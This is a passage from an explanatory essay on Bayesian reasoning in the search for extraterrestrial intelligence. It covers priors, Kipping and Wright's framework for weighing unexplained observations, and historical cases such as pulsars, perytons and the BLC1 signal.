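where ln is the natural logarithm, hence the name "log log prior". On this scale, the values of P from 1 down to 10⁻²¹ take up about 3.9 units. The whole scale, down to the smallest value that physics might allow, is about 282 units long. The probability that we have company is therefore about 3.9 / 282, or 1.4 per cent, instead of 10⁻¹²². Lacki preferred a less extreme lower limit, based on the number of possible genome sequences, which gives 18 per cent. Other assumptions gave results between 1.4 and 47 per cent.

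Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord reached a similarly wide range with a different method in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the fraction of planets on which life begins. For each factor they put in the whole range of values that current knowledge allows, rather than the usual single guess, and they took account of the fact that we have seen no other civilisations. They found a 53 to 99.6 per cent chance that we are alone in our galaxy, and a 39 to 85 per cent chance for the observable Universe.

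Their approach also explains how the expected number of other civilisations can be high even when there is a good chance that none exist. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a million civilisations and a 99 per cent chance of none, the expected number is 10,000, but we are probably alone.

Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025), in *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence*, put the burden of proof on the other side. They cite an estimate of 10²² habitable planets in the observable Universe and argue that the extraordinary claim is that only Earth has a technological civilisation. This is persuasive only if the chance of such a civilisation arising on any one planet is not tiny. Lacki argues that we know the number of planets quite well but can't conclude anything from it until we know that chance, which could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

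Even if we agreed on the probability that aliens exist, we would still need a prior for whether a given object is theirs, and that prior depends on the kind of object. Ćirković (2022), in *Alien technology, conjunction and ergodicity*, disputes Cowie's view that thin sails are more likely than Dyson spheres. He argues that a society that can build jet aircraft can also build horse-drawn chariots, yet an alien looking at Earth today would see many jets and almost no chariots, because new technologies replace old ones. He adds that a Dyson sphere might last for millions of years and be visible across the galaxy, whereas a sail would be visible only briefly, and only to the inhabitants of the system it passes through. He estimates that observing a sphere is perhaps 6 to 12 orders of magnitude more likely. That estimate is very rough and assumes that somebody builds the spheres, but the chariot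 argument seems right, and it weakens Cowie's case for the sail.

Adding detail to a hypothesis also lowers its prior. "This object is alien" must be at least as probable as "this object is alien and is a solar sail". Ćirković asked roughly a dozen astrobiologists to compare two statements of this kind about 'Oumuamua, and reports that they did even worse than people usually do on such questions. But a detailed hypothesis makes sharper predictions, so passing a test can give it a larger Bayes factor.

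Nobody can calculate one correct prior from all this. Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches*, calls the prior odds of finding a technosignature a subjective assessment that data can inform but scientists will still disagree about. Priors can also change without any new observation. Wright once thought it extremely unlikely that an earlier technological species had lived on Earth, because he presumed it would have left obvious traces. Then a paper by Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank convinced him that the traces might not be obvious. He still thinks the idea unlikely, but no longer puts its probability very close to zero.

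### Objections to the maxim

Deming, a geologist, complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so people can use the word against any idea outside the mainstream. He gives the example of geologists who proposed in 2007 that a comet or asteroid had struck North America about 12,900 years ago and cooled the climate. They had physical evidence, including layers of sediment rich in iridium, but two critics called the idea an "extraordinary claim" that needed "extraordinary evidence". Deming points out that Truzzi's definition of the extraordinary as the unexpected doesn't help much, because different people expect different things.

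Deming prefers a definition that he finds in Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations directly contradict it, and extraordinary evidence is a larger number of observations supporting it. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one sightings of floating lead to establish that it floats. By this standard, a claim of an alien signal is not extraordinary, since no large number of observations directly contradicts it.

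This definition is clear, but it gives strange results. Deming says that if an experimenter reports heat from cold fusion, and nobody has ever tried exactly the same set-up, there is one observation in favour and none against. That leaves out everything else physicists know about nuclear reactions. A claim can also be improbable without any contrary observations. We know before drawing any balls from Laplace's urn that the first will probably not be black. Deming replies that scientists, unlike Laplace, don't know what is in the urn. That is a fair description of the problem with priors, but it is a reason to be unsure of the odds, not to treat them as even.

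The Bayesian reading is vague too, but it lets people state their disagreement in numbers. If one astronomer puts the prior odds at one to a thousand and another at one to a billion, each can say how much evidence would change their mind. A Bayes factor of ten billion would convince them both.

Ćirković thinks the maxim is misleading for a different reason. He argues that claims about alien intelligence are claims about the physical universe, like claims about the Higgs boson, and need "as much evidence as any other scientific claim". He regards "extraordinary" as a label that comes from human history and culture. He is right that the standard for acceptance should be the same. If scientists accept other claims at posterior odds of 100 to 1, they should accept claims about alien intelligence at the same odds. But the evidence needed to reach those odds depends on the prior odds. Ćirković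 himself relies on this when he argues that Dyson spheres have a better prior case than small probes, so even on his view, two claims about alien technology can need different amounts of evidence.

The objection with the most practical weight comes from Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb. They argue that the maxim has become a way to discourage research, because scientists call alien intelligence extraordinary and withhold the money to search for it, so the extraordinary evidence is never collected. They contrast the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope expected to cost more than 10 billion dollars, with SETI, which has received almost no US federal money since 1993. They would amend the maxim so that hypotheses require evidence "and sufficient funding to collect that evidence".

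The shortage of money is real, but they give little evidence that Sagan's maxim caused it. By their own account, the senator who ended NASA's programme in 1993 called it "the Great Martian Chase", and scientists and politicians laughed at the subject. Such ridicule doesn't depend on a theory of evidence. They also say the new telescope won't be able to detect alien intelligence, but Haqq-Misra expects it could look for signs of industry, such as nitrogen dioxide in the air of distant planets.

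Wright replies to Loeb by distinguishing between proposing an alien hypothesis and accepting it. Arguing that other people assign the hypothesis too small a prior probability doesn't take extraordinary evidence, but claiming that its posterior probability is close to one does. Wright wants scientists to publish unlikely hypotheses, provided that they reason soundly and, ideally, say how to test them, because every great discovery seemed unlikely at some point. He thinks the maxim matters most when searchers find something that looks like another Wow! signal and begin to hope, and that they should then be their own harshest critics.

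The maxim allows searching, but it doesn't settle how much a search is worth. A low prior reduces the chance that a search will succeed, and a funding agency can reasonably consider that along with the cost of the search and the value of a discovery. There can be a strong case for taking another look at a candidate that astronomers already have. In the worked example, the first observation left the odds at one to a thousand. If a second, independent test supplied a factor of 10,000, the odds would rise to ten to one in favour.

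## How strong must the evidence be, in numbers?

Searchers have to calculate their Bayes factor from how often their method gives right and wrong results, and they don't know all the ways it can go wrong. In *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, the astronomers David Kipping and Jason Wright do this calculation in a form that applies to any search for alien life, from radio signals to fossils on Mars.

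### What one detection is worth

Kipping and Wright imagine a search that examines targets, such as stars, and records whether it detects some phenomenon in each one. Two numbers describe how good the search is. The true positive probability, TPP, is the chance that it picks up the phenomenon in a target that has it. The confounding positive probability, CPP, is the chance that something else produces a detection, whether or not the phenomenon is there.

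Suppose first that the phenomenon never occurs. Every detection then has some other cause, so the probability of a detection is CPP. Now suppose that it occurs in some fraction of the targets. Nobody knows the fraction, so Kipping and Wright treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which makes it 1/2 on average. The probability of a detection is then

CPP + (1 − CPP) × TPP / 2

Dividing this by CPP gives the Bayes factor for a single detection:

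Bayes factor = 1 + (TPP / 2) × (1 / CPP − 1)

For a search with a TPP of 0.9 and a CPP of 0.01, this comes to 1 + 0.45 × 99, or about 46. If the telescope were much less sensitive and TPP fell to 0.5, the factor would still be about 26. If CPP rose to 0.5 instead, the factor would drop to 1.45, which is almost no evidence. A searcher with numbers like these should worry more about false alarms than about missed signals.

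A non-detection has a Bayes factor of 1 − TPP/2, which is never below 1/2 because the phenomenon might still occur in other targets. Even a perfect search would have to find nine empty targets in a row to cut the odds that the phenomenon exists by a factor of ten, whereas a single detection with a CPP of zero would prove that it exists.

If TPP is 0 or CPP is 1, the Bayes factor is 1 whatever the searchers see, so the search provides no evidence either way. Kipping and Wright call such searches "impotent".

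### Could aliens explain this?

Kipping and Wright compare three ways of labelling the data, which they call Experiments A, B and C. In Experiment A, an observation counts as a detection if aliens could explain it. The trouble is that aliens could explain anything, since nobody knows the limits of what they can do. They might have arranged the galaxies in a telescope image, or they might be the reason your door swings at night. Every target is therefore a detection, including all the targets that no alien has ever touched. That makes CPP equal to 1, and

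Bayes factor = 1 + (TPP / 2) × (1 / 1 − 1) = 1

Kipping and Wright call this difficulty "unbounded explanatory capacity". It is why the statement "aliens could have done it", though true, adds nothing to the case for an alien signal.

They also write that, on the alien hypothesis, the probability of the data is close to one for any observation. That can't be literally true, because the probabilities of all the possible observations must add up to one. If aliens are equally likely to do any of a thousand things, each has a probability of one in a thousand. This weakens the alien hypothesis, since a natural explanation that predicts the observation only roughly may still give it a higher probability than that.

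Aliens with unlimited abilities could also hide from any search, which Kipping and Wright call "unbounded avoidance capacity". If a rover finds no life on Mars, for example, the life may be deep underground. TPP then approaches 0, and the Bayes factor again approaches 1. Kipping and Wright argue that even if we assume aliens are less elusive and set TPP at a low value such as 0.01, that figure depends on the aliens' abilities and intentions, which nobody knows in advance.

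They make an exception for hypotheses with well-defined limits. A Dyson sphere must give off waste heat, so astronomers can look for one and fail to find it. The objection applies to "aliens" without further description, which is usually what people mean when they point to an unexplained observation.

### Looking for what nature cannot do

In Experiment B, an observation counts as a detection only if no non-alien process could have produced it. Non-alien processes include humans and their machines as well as lifeless nature. Kipping and Wright avoid the word "natural" because aliens, if they exist, are part of nature too. A detection would show that aliens exist, since every other explanation would be ruled out.

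Nobody can carry out Experiment B, though, because nobody has a complete list of non-alien processes. Some detections will come from undiscovered processes, so the searchers don't know their own CPP. Statisticians often deal with an unknown number by averaging over its possible values, but Kipping and Wright see no justification for giving every value of CPP the same weight. The history of mistaken alien claims suggests that unknown processes may cause false detections very often. If they do, an equal-weight average would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

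Large surveys make this worse, because they always contain outliers. Suppose that the infrared brightness of ordinary stars follows a bell curve around its expected value. About 3 stars in 100,000 will be more than four standard deviations too bright by chance. A survey of 320,000 stars will contain about ten of them, and if it measures ten independent properties of each star, it will contain about a hundred stars that are extreme in at least one property. An astronomer who came across one of these stars alone would think chance a very poor explanation, even though a survey of that size should be expected to contain such stars.

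Natural explanations make definite predictions, so they sometimes fail by chance. The alien hypothesis never fails, so anyone who looks only at the failures will think it is the better explanation. Kipping and Wright compare this to publication bias, in which journals favor striking results, some of which are flukes.

To judge whether outliers are unusual, astronomers can predict how many there should be and count them. If they expect ten and find ten, they have no evidence of anything unusual. But the prediction can be wrong, because real measurements often don't follow a bell curve so far from the middle, and astronomers know least about how ordinary stars behave at the extremes.

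Kipping discusses a real survey of this kind in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*. In 2024, Suazo and colleagues compared about 320,000 infrared sources with models of Dyson spheres. Roughly 11,000 matched, and further tests cut these to seven. Kipping's formula, applied to the 11,000 matches, gives a Bayes factor of about 29 in favour of the sample containing no Dyson spheres. The alternative hypothesis is that some fraction of the stars have Dyson spheres, with every fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely. The result therefore counts against Dyson spheres being common, but it has almost no bearing on whether one star in 100,000 has one.

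### The final odds

Experiment C tests only whether an observation is inconsistent with the *known* non-alien processes. Searchers can measure TPP and CPP for this test because they know what those processes do. However, a detection shows only that something new is present, which could be aliens or an undiscovered non-alien process. Kipping and Wright point out that either would be a major discovery, and that this has long been part of SETI's appeal.

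Let π (a variable here, not the number) be the prior odds that the cause lies outside the known processes, and let K be the Bayes factor of the observation against the known processes. After the observation, the odds that the cause is something new are πK. To separate aliens from other new causes, let u be the probability that the cause is an undiscovered non-alien process, given that the known ones have failed. Under the same condition, the probability that it is aliens is 1 − u.

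Give the known processes one share of the probability. Something new then has πK shares, of which undiscovered processes have u × πK and aliens have (1 − u) × πK. The odds of aliens against everything else, O, are the aliens' shares divided by all the others:

O = (1 − u)πK / (uπK + 1)

Dividing the top and bottom by πK gives

O = (1 − u) / (u + 1/(πK))

Suppose that something new is 1,000 times as probable as any known process, but that when known processes do not explain an observation, the cause is an undiscovered natural process 99 per cent of the time (u = 0.99). Then O = 0.01 / (0.99 + 0.001), which is about 0.01, or 99 to 1 against aliens. If scientists understand the field so well that u is only 0.05, then O = 0.95 / (0.05 + 0.001), or about 19 to 1 in favour.

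Now suppose that the searchers are certain that no known process was responsible. πK is then unlimited, 1/(πK) disappears, and

O = (1 − u) / u

For this to exceed 10, a common threshold for strong evidence, u must be below 1/11, or 9.09 per cent. In general, u must be less than 1 / (1 + the required odds), a rule Kipping and Wright call "The Alien Hunter's Criterion". Anyone who claims odds of ten to one for aliens on the basis of an unexplained observation is implicitly claiming that u is below 9.09 per cent.

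| u | Odds of aliens if πK = 10 | Odds if πK = 1,000 | Odds if πK is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 6.3 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 9.0 | 90 | 99 |

People tend to suspect aliens more strongly the harder an observation is to explain, which is right only up to a point. If πK is only 10, the odds can't reach ten to one even with a tiny u, so a larger K helps. But a stranger observation raises only K, and however large K gets, the odds can't exceed (1 − u)/u. With u at 0.05, making the observation a million times harder for known processes to explain moves the odds from 18.6 to 19. Near that limit, extra strangeness favours an undiscovered process just as much as it favours aliens.

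Kipping and Wright mostly describe u as a measure of how complete our knowledge of nature is. But u also depends on how probable aliens are, because (1 − u)/u is the prior odds of aliens against an undiscovered process. Suppose that an undiscovered process has one chance in a million of affecting a given star, and aliens have one chance in a billion. Astronomers would then understand that star extremely well, yet u would be 0.999. To meet the criterion for odds of ten to one, one must show that aliens are more than ten times as probable as an undiscovered process, which raises the same problems as estimating the prior probability of aliens.

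### When the observation itself points to aliens

This ceiling on the odds depends on Kipping and Wright's stated assumption that the data don't help to choose between aliens and an undiscovered process. The assumption is fair when all we have is an anomaly, because if nobody has described either the aliens or the process, neither predicts the observation better than the other.

Other observations might do more. Let L be the Bayes factor for aliens against undiscovered processes, and let K now compare undiscovered processes with known ones. The aliens' shares are multiplied by L, so

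O = L(1 − u) / (u + 1/(πK))

When L is 1, this is the same formula as before. If L is 1,000 in the discouraging case where u is 0.99 and πK is 1,000, the odds go from 99 to 1 against aliens to about 10 to 1 in favour, although u is still far above 9.09 per cent.

Kipping's example of a signal with a very large L is a laser whose pulses encode the number π to 100 places in binary. Nobody can list every undiscovered process, but it is hard to imagine one that would produce such a signal. By contrast, many things can block a star's light and cause an odd dip.

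L is also a judgement, because it depends on how often a process nobody has thought of would produce the observation. But it can be much easier to judge than u. L can be large only if the alien hypothesis makes the observation likely, so somebody has to say what the aliens are supposed to be doing.

Kipping and Wright sum up their result by saying that looking for aliens is pointless if there is even a small chance that an incomplete understanding of nature could mislead you. That seems too strong even on their own formula, which allows a u of 9 per cent. Their result is a good reason not to stop at an unexplained observation, but a much weaker reason not to search, since a search may find a candidate that astronomers can then test in ways that give a large L.

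### Can anyone estimate u?

Kipping and Wright call meeting their criterion "a formidable challenge", and their example of oxygen and methane shows why. Many astronomers regard finding both gases on a distant planet as much better evidence of life than oxygen alone, because the gases destroy each other and something must keep replacing them. But a lifeless planet with oxygen could have a moon with a methane atmosphere, like Saturn's moon Titan, and the two would probably appear as one object in a telescope. Now that this explanation is known, astronomers can look for such a moon, and u ought to be lower. But the lifeless ways of making oxygen that researchers have already found suggest that there are more to find.

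Quanta Magazine's *Doubts Grow About the Biosignature Approach to Alien Hunting* (2024) describes the same problem with a closely related quantity, the probability that a lifeless planet would produce a given sign. Vickers and colleagues think that while research into how lifeless processes imitate life is at such an early stage, the responsible answer is "We just don't know". If you used 0.5 to express your ignorance, you would have no reason to think the true value was near it. Surveying experts wouldn't narrow the range if some of them had no idea, because it would then run from 0 to 1. Even knowing that scientists had explored half the possibilities wouldn't help much, because the other half might contain no plausible explanations or several.

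Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing confidence in words instead of numbers, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The panel rates its findings from low to very high confidence, according to how good the evidence is and how far scientists agree. Vickers and colleagues apply this approach to rock structures in Greenland. In 2016 a team ruled out the known non-biological causes and identified the structures as 3.7-billion-year-old fossils. Two years later, other researchers explained them as deformed rock. Under this scheme, confidence in the fossils would have been undefined in 2016, because nobody else had had time to examine them, and low a few years later. The scheme avoids false precision and makes people wait for criticism. It doesn't remove the problem of u, however, since scientists who have all overlooked the same process will still agree.

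Kipping has also worked out what happens if searchers refuse to guess. He imagines a survey with perfect instruments in which every planet shows some sign of life. He gives equal weight to every possible value for the fraction of planets where life produces the sign, and does the same for the rate at which something else produces it. After N planets, the Bayes factor in favour of life is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

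This sum grows slowly. After 25 planets, about the number that astronomers hope to survey with the Habitable Worlds Observatory, it is 3.9. It reaches 10 after 12,366 planets, all positive. Two other ways of expressing ignorance raise the number of planets needed to about 44 trillion and 67 trillion. Adding planets helps so little because a lifeless process that operates everywhere would explain the results just as well as life everywhere would.

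The requirement falls sharply if the searchers set an upper limit on the rate of confounders. With a limit of 90 per cent, 14 positive planets are enough. A limit of 99.9 per cent requires 461, and 99.99 per cent requires 2,165. Kipping doubts that anyone could justify choosing one of the last two limits over the other, although the choice changes the size of the survey almost fivefold.

His workaround is to compare two groups of planets with the same rate of confounders but different rates of life. If the sign turns up much more often in one group, an unknown process that affects both equally can't explain the difference. With 12 planets in each group, 40 of the 169 possible results would be strong evidence for life, typically those in which one group has at least seven more detections than the other. Such a result gives a large L without an estimate of the rate of confounders.

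Choosing the groups is difficult, because whatever makes life more common in one group may also change the chemistry of its planets. Kipping tentatively suggests comparing Earth-like planets that have a similar neighbour with those that don't, because life might spread between neighbours. He admits there may not be enough suitable planets, and that astronomers could easily put some in the wrong group.

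### Signs that nothing else produces

Researchers can also choose signs that are unlikely to have another cause. Foote, Sinhadc and colleagues (2022), in *False positives and the challenge of testing the alien hypothesis*, argue that high confidence in a detection of life needs either a strong prior case for life in that place or a sign with no false positives. If only life can produce the sign, the prior doesn't matter. Otherwise, the lower the prior, the rarer false positives must be. Suppose life always produces the sign and the prior odds of life are 1 to 10. To reach odds of 10 to 1 in favor of life, the false positive rate must be 1 in 100. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the rate must be 1 in 10,000, because 1/1,000 divided by 1/10,000 is 10.

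Foote and colleagues use recent claims about Venus and Saturn's moon Enceladus as case studies. The astronomers who reported phosphine gas on Venus tested many known chemical processes and found most far too weak to produce it. They had no estimate of how likely life on Venus was, so they could not say how likely it was that life had made the gas. A study of methane from Enceladus found that life was the better explanation if life was fairly likely to have begun there.

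Kipping is wary of both routes because a strong prior lets searchers find what they already expected, and because he doubts that anyone can be certain what lifeless matter cannot do. *Life on the Edge* (2025) compares a very low false positive probability to a proof by contradiction, in which we accept an explanation if every alternative is much less likely. A low false positive probability is therefore not enough if the explanation is even less likely. If a false positive has a probability of one in a billion and a true positive has a probability of one in a trillion, the odds after a detection are still a thousand to one against aliens.

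Lingam, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2023) say in *Technosignatures* that an ideal technosignature should have a low risk of false positives and a high enough prior probability. Because the prior is hard to estimate, they also use measures from medical testing that don't require it, such as the Youden index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A perfect test scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Artificial electromagnetic signals, artifacts and chlorofluorocarbons (industrial gases once common in refrigerators) do well in their assessment.

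The index is useful for deciding what to look for, but not for deciding whether to believe a detection. The smoke alarm in the earlier example scores 0.95 − 0.01, or 0.94, yet when it goes off, the chance of a fire is under 9 per cent. The false positive rate also has to include false positives from undiscovered processes, so it depends on u.

In *Bayesian approach to SETI*, Grimaldi and Marcy (2018) deliberately leave out false positives and calculate what a genuine signal would imply. If astronomers found one as powerful as the Arecibo radar within about 1,000 light years, they could be almost certain that more than 100 similar signals were crossing the Earth. Anyone who believes a candidate signal is genuine could test that belief by looking for the others, although most would come from much farther away and be harder to detect.

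### UFO reports

Kipping and Wright apply their framework to UFOs, where the gap between "unidentified" and "alien" is especially wide. Asking whether aliens could explain a sighting is Experiment A, and we learn nothing from it. For Experiment B, investigators would need to know about every balloon, bird, drone and spy satellite in the sky at the time, and be sure that perspective had not misled the witness.

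In Experiment C, Kipping and Wright generously suppose that the witness is perfect, with a TPP of 1 and a CPP of 0. K is then infinite, so there really was an object that the witness could not identify. The odds that the object was alien are (1 − u)/u, where u is the probability that an unidentified object is something other than aliens. If one unidentified object in 10,000 were alien, the odds would be about 1 to 10,000. Better witnesses can't improve these odds, because they only make it more certain that the object was there.

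A believer can improve the argument by pointing to objects that do something no known object can do, such as turning at impossible speeds. Kipping and Wright accept that u might then be small, and note that this reasoning motivates the Galileo Project, Loeb's programme to record such objects with instruments. But witnesses sometimes misjudge, misremember or imagine things, and how often they do so matters more when the reported movement is more extraordinary.

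Measuring that would take a control group of witnesses watching a sky that certainly had no aliens in it. If aliens are supposed to visit often, go everywhere and have extreme abilities, no such sky exists. Cameras have the same problem, because alien craft that were always around would be part of the background investigators used to measure errors. Kipping and Wright do not call this problem unsolvable, but nobody can calculate K until somebody measures CPP and TPP.

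Investigators can still rule out particular causes of error. *A Civilian Astronomer's Guide to UAP Research* (2024) describes how the VASCO project searched photographic plates from the early 1950s for artificial objects in orbit. The plates were made several years before anyone had launched a satellite, so no human satellite could have produced a false detection, although a flaw in a plate still could.

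## What became of radio signals once suspected to be artificial?

Since the 1960s, radio astronomers have several times had to ask whether a strange signal came from an alien transmitter. They later identified most of these signals, so we can see which tests settled the question and how long they took.

### CTA-102

In 1960 astronomers detected two radio sources, later catalogued as CTA-21 and CTA-102, that looked like points and were brightest near 900 megahertz. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev thought this was about the best frequency for signalling across great distances, and in 1964 he suggested that the two sources might be civilisations doing so. Such civilisations would need enormous power, and he sorted them into three types by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a whole galaxy.

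Frank Drake, a pioneer of radio SETI, called Kardashev's theory "extremely unlikely" in *Space*, Time's report on it. He admitted that nobody could explain the signals yet, but he didn't think they were suitable for communicating across space.

Gennady Sholomitskii then found that CTA-102 varied in brightness by about 30 per cent over 100 to 120 days. This was so fast for such a powerful source that the source seemed likely to destroy itself, according to CSIRO's *Remembering Nikolay Kardashev*. Kardashev and his former teacher Iosif Shklovsky held a press conference, and on 14 April 1965 *Pravda* reported that aliens were signalling the Earth.

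Two astronomers in California had already identified CTA-102 as a quasar, a very bright object. In May, Berry (1965) reported in Caltech's magazine that Maarten Schmidt had measured its redshift, the stretching of its light that shows how fast it is receding. It was moving away at 114,000 miles a second, which put it billions of light years from Earth. Its spectrum showed the same carbon and magnesium lines as another quasar's.

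CTA-102's distance alone didn't rule out Kardashev's third type of civilisation, which could be detectable from billions of light years away. But CTA-102 now belonged to a known class of objects, and nothing about it required an artificial transmitter. Astronomers took longer to explain why its signal varied. Western astronomers didn't take the variation seriously until Richard Hunstead confirmed it in 1972, and researchers later showed that such compact sources twinkle as their radio waves pass through the gas between the stars.

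### The first pulsar

In August 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed some "scruff" on the paper charts from a new radio telescope. It reappeared about four minutes earlier each day, as stars do because the Earth orbits the Sun. On about 28 November a faster recorder showed that the scruff was a series of short pulses about 1.3 seconds apart. The group nicknamed the source LGM, for "little green men".

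Accounts differ on how seriously the discoverers of pulsars considered aliens. In *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, Penny (2013) concludes from letters and recollections that Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, and the head of the group, Martin Ryle, seriously considered the possibility for about three weeks. The geophysicist Edward Bullard had told Hewish that a signal confined to a narrow band of frequencies probably came from an intelligent source, and this signal was narrow-band. Ryle suggested, half joking, that they burn the records in case someone replied and brought on an invasion. Bell, now Bell Burnell, disputes Penny's account and says that the little green men were always a joke.

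Hewish reasoned that a civilisation would probably transmit from a planet, and that a planet orbits a star. While the planet moves away from us, each pulse has farther to travel than the one before, so the pulses arrive more widely spaced. While it approaches, they arrive closer together. This is the Doppler effect. For a transmitter moving away at speed v, with c for the speed of light,

observed interval = true interval × (1 + v/c)

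The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, or one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. If the pulses came from a planet like ours, with its orbit edge-on to us, the interval of 1.3 seconds would vary by up to 0.13 milliseconds either way. That is tiny, but the differences add up over some 65,000 pulses a day. Suppose that Hewish had measured the interval exactly on the first day and used it to predict all the later pulses. After 25 days, they could have been about 45 seconds early or late. (He also had to allow for the Earth's own motion, which has the same effect.)

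Hewish timed the pulses from about 11 December to 5 January and found no sign that their source was in orbit. Meanwhile his colleague Peter Scheuer explained why the signal seemed to occupy a narrow band. The thin gas between the stars slows low radio frequencies more than high ones, an effect called dispersion. A pulse that covers many frequencies therefore reaches us with the high ones first, and a receiver picks up only a narrow part of it at any moment. On 21 December Bell found a second source in another part of the sky. She thought it very unlikely that two civilisations would signal to the same planet at the same time on the same improbable frequency.

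Hewish's group dropped the alien hypothesis in the first week of January 1968. Hewish did not think of neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars, until the middle of the month, so for about a week the group had rejected aliens without having another explanation. Their paper, published in February, suggested that the stars were vibrating. Astronomers later worked out that the stars, which came to be called pulsars, were rotating.

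Penny points out that the evidence against aliens wasn't conclusive. Aliens could have put a transmitter far from any star, and several sources might only mean that aliens are common. Hewish's test was useful because it could rule out a specific hypothesis, that the transmitter was on a planet. But finding an orbit would have been weak evidence for aliens, because astronomers now know of many pulsars that orbit other stars, and their pulses show the kind of shift he was looking for.

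### Microwave ovens

Between 1998 and 2015 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded 46 short bursts that swept down in frequency, much like a pulse that has crossed interstellar gas. Astronomers called them perytons. They did not suspect aliens, because perytons appeared in all 13 of the receiver's beams at once, whereas a distant source usually appears in one or a few. All the published perytons had also arrived during office hours. But nobody knew what caused them. *What Perytons Aren't, and Might Be* (2014) listed speculative possibilities, including power supplies, fluorescent lamps and microwave ovens.

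Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, traced the signals to microwave ovens on the site. In January 2015, a new interference monitor picked up emission at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, the range in which microwave ovens work, at the time of each of three new perytons. The team then ran the site's ovens with a mug of water inside. On 12 March, they pointed the telescope in the directions where perytons were most common, let the ovens finish their cycles, and detected no perytons. On 17 March, they opened the door of the staff kitchen's oven while it was still running and detected three perytons, each at the moment the door opened.

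The method worked about half the time, and only when the receiver had a clear line of sight to the oven. If the team had relied on the test of 12 March, they would have wrongly ruled out microwave ovens. Ruling out a known cause therefore requires the right test, and researchers may not know in advance what that test is. Once the team could produce perytons deliberately, little doubt remained about their source. The explanation came 17 years after the first recorded burst and four years after the first published report.

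### Fast radio bursts

Perytons had cast doubt on fast radio bursts, flashes of radio waves that last a few milliseconds, which astronomers first reported in 2007. Petroff and colleagues showed that the ovens at Parkes could not have caused the first reported burst. Real bursts also follow the law of dispersion exactly, while perytons follow it only roughly. The amount of dispersion in the bursts implies that most of them come from far outside our galaxy.

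In *Fast Radio Bursts from Extragalactic Light Sails*, Lingam and Loeb (2017) asked whether fast radio bursts, of which only 17 were then on record, could come from alien transmitters. The transmitters would use radio beams to push light sails, thin sheets that accelerate under the pressure of radiation, and we would see a brief flash as a beam swept past the Earth. For a beam from a few billion light years away to look as bright as a real burst, it would need about 10¹⁸ watts and a transmitter about twice as wide as the Earth.

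They estimated this size in two ways, from how much starlight such a transmitter could collect and from how large it could be while water still kept it cool. They also calculated that the best frequency for pushing a sail was about 1.5 gigahertz, within the range where telescopes detect the bursts. They wrote that these coincidences "lend some credence" to an artificial origin.

The first coincidence is weaker than it looks. Lingam and Loeb assumed starlight as bright as sunlight at Earth, about 1,400 watts per square metre, and a surface at the boiling point of water, which radiates about 1,100. These figures are close because a planet receiving that much starlight is about warm enough for liquid water, so the two calculations were bound to give similar sizes. The frequency depends on other assumptions, including that the craft accelerates at the strength of Earth's gravity and nearly reaches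 the speed of light. The transmitter must also broadcast over a wide range of frequencies, which they admit is unorthodox engineering.

They did, however, say how to test the idea. A sail would cast a shadow in the beam, so a burst should have several peaks in a symmetrical pattern. They also said that a burst in our own galaxy could settle the origin, and estimated that we would see one about every 300 years.

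On 28 April 2020, the CHIME telescope in Canada and STARE2, a set of small antennas in the south-western United States, detected a millisecond radio burst from SGR 1935+2154, a magnetar in the Milky Way. A magnetar is a neutron star with an extremely strong magnetic field. Space telescopes detected X-rays from the same star at the same time. The burst was weaker than those from other galaxies but far brighter than any radio burst that astronomers had seen from a magnetar before.

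Astronomers have since recorded thousands of fast radio bursts, and some sources have produced many. Magnetars are the leading explanation, but theorists disagree about how they produce the radio waves. One repeating source is in a cluster of very old stars, where astronomers would not expect the young magnetars that the usual theory requires. There may be more than one kind of source, and scientists now mostly debate which natural sources produce the bursts.

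### BLC1

Breakthrough Listen's most promising signal came from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The Parkes telescope observed the star for 26 hours over six days in April and May 2019 to look for flares, and the project searched the same observations for narrow tones. In *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*, Smith, Price and colleagues (2021) describe finding a tone that they named BLC1, for "Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1".

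The researchers used the standard method for recognising interference, which is to point the telescope at the star, then away from it, then back again. A radio dish is most sensitive in the direction it points, but a strong transmitter nearby leaks in from the side wherever the dish points. A tone from the star should therefore disappear whenever the telescope turns away, while a tone from a local transmitter usually should not.

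The software found 4,172,702 narrow tones, of which 5,160 appeared in more than one pointing at the star and in none of the pointings away from it. The team inspected plots of these 5,160 by eye and discarded any that were faintly visible in the pointings away from the star or that resembled known interference, which left only BLC1.

The signal was at about 982.002 megahertz and was less than 4 hertz wide, far narrower than any known natural source could produce. Its frequency drifted upwards by 0.03 to 0.04 hertz per second, which a fixed transmitter on the ground would not normally do. Smith and colleagues followed it for about two and a half hours, and it lasted five hours including a later reappearance. No transmitter was registered at that frequency in Australia, and the band is reserved for aircraft.

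Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, then tried to identify the signal. First they checked the equipment and the pointings. Because the main aim was to catch flares, the telescope had spent 30 minutes at a time on the star but only five on each comparison object. Most of those objects were quasars, which add radio noise of their own. A constant tone would therefore look about three times fainter in the comparison pointings. BLC1 was on average 18 times as strong as the noise, so it would have dropped to about 6, below the software's threshold of 10 but still detectable in a careful search. They searched all nine comparison pointings and found nothing in eight. The ninth showed a faint tone that didn't drift, which they judged inconclusive.

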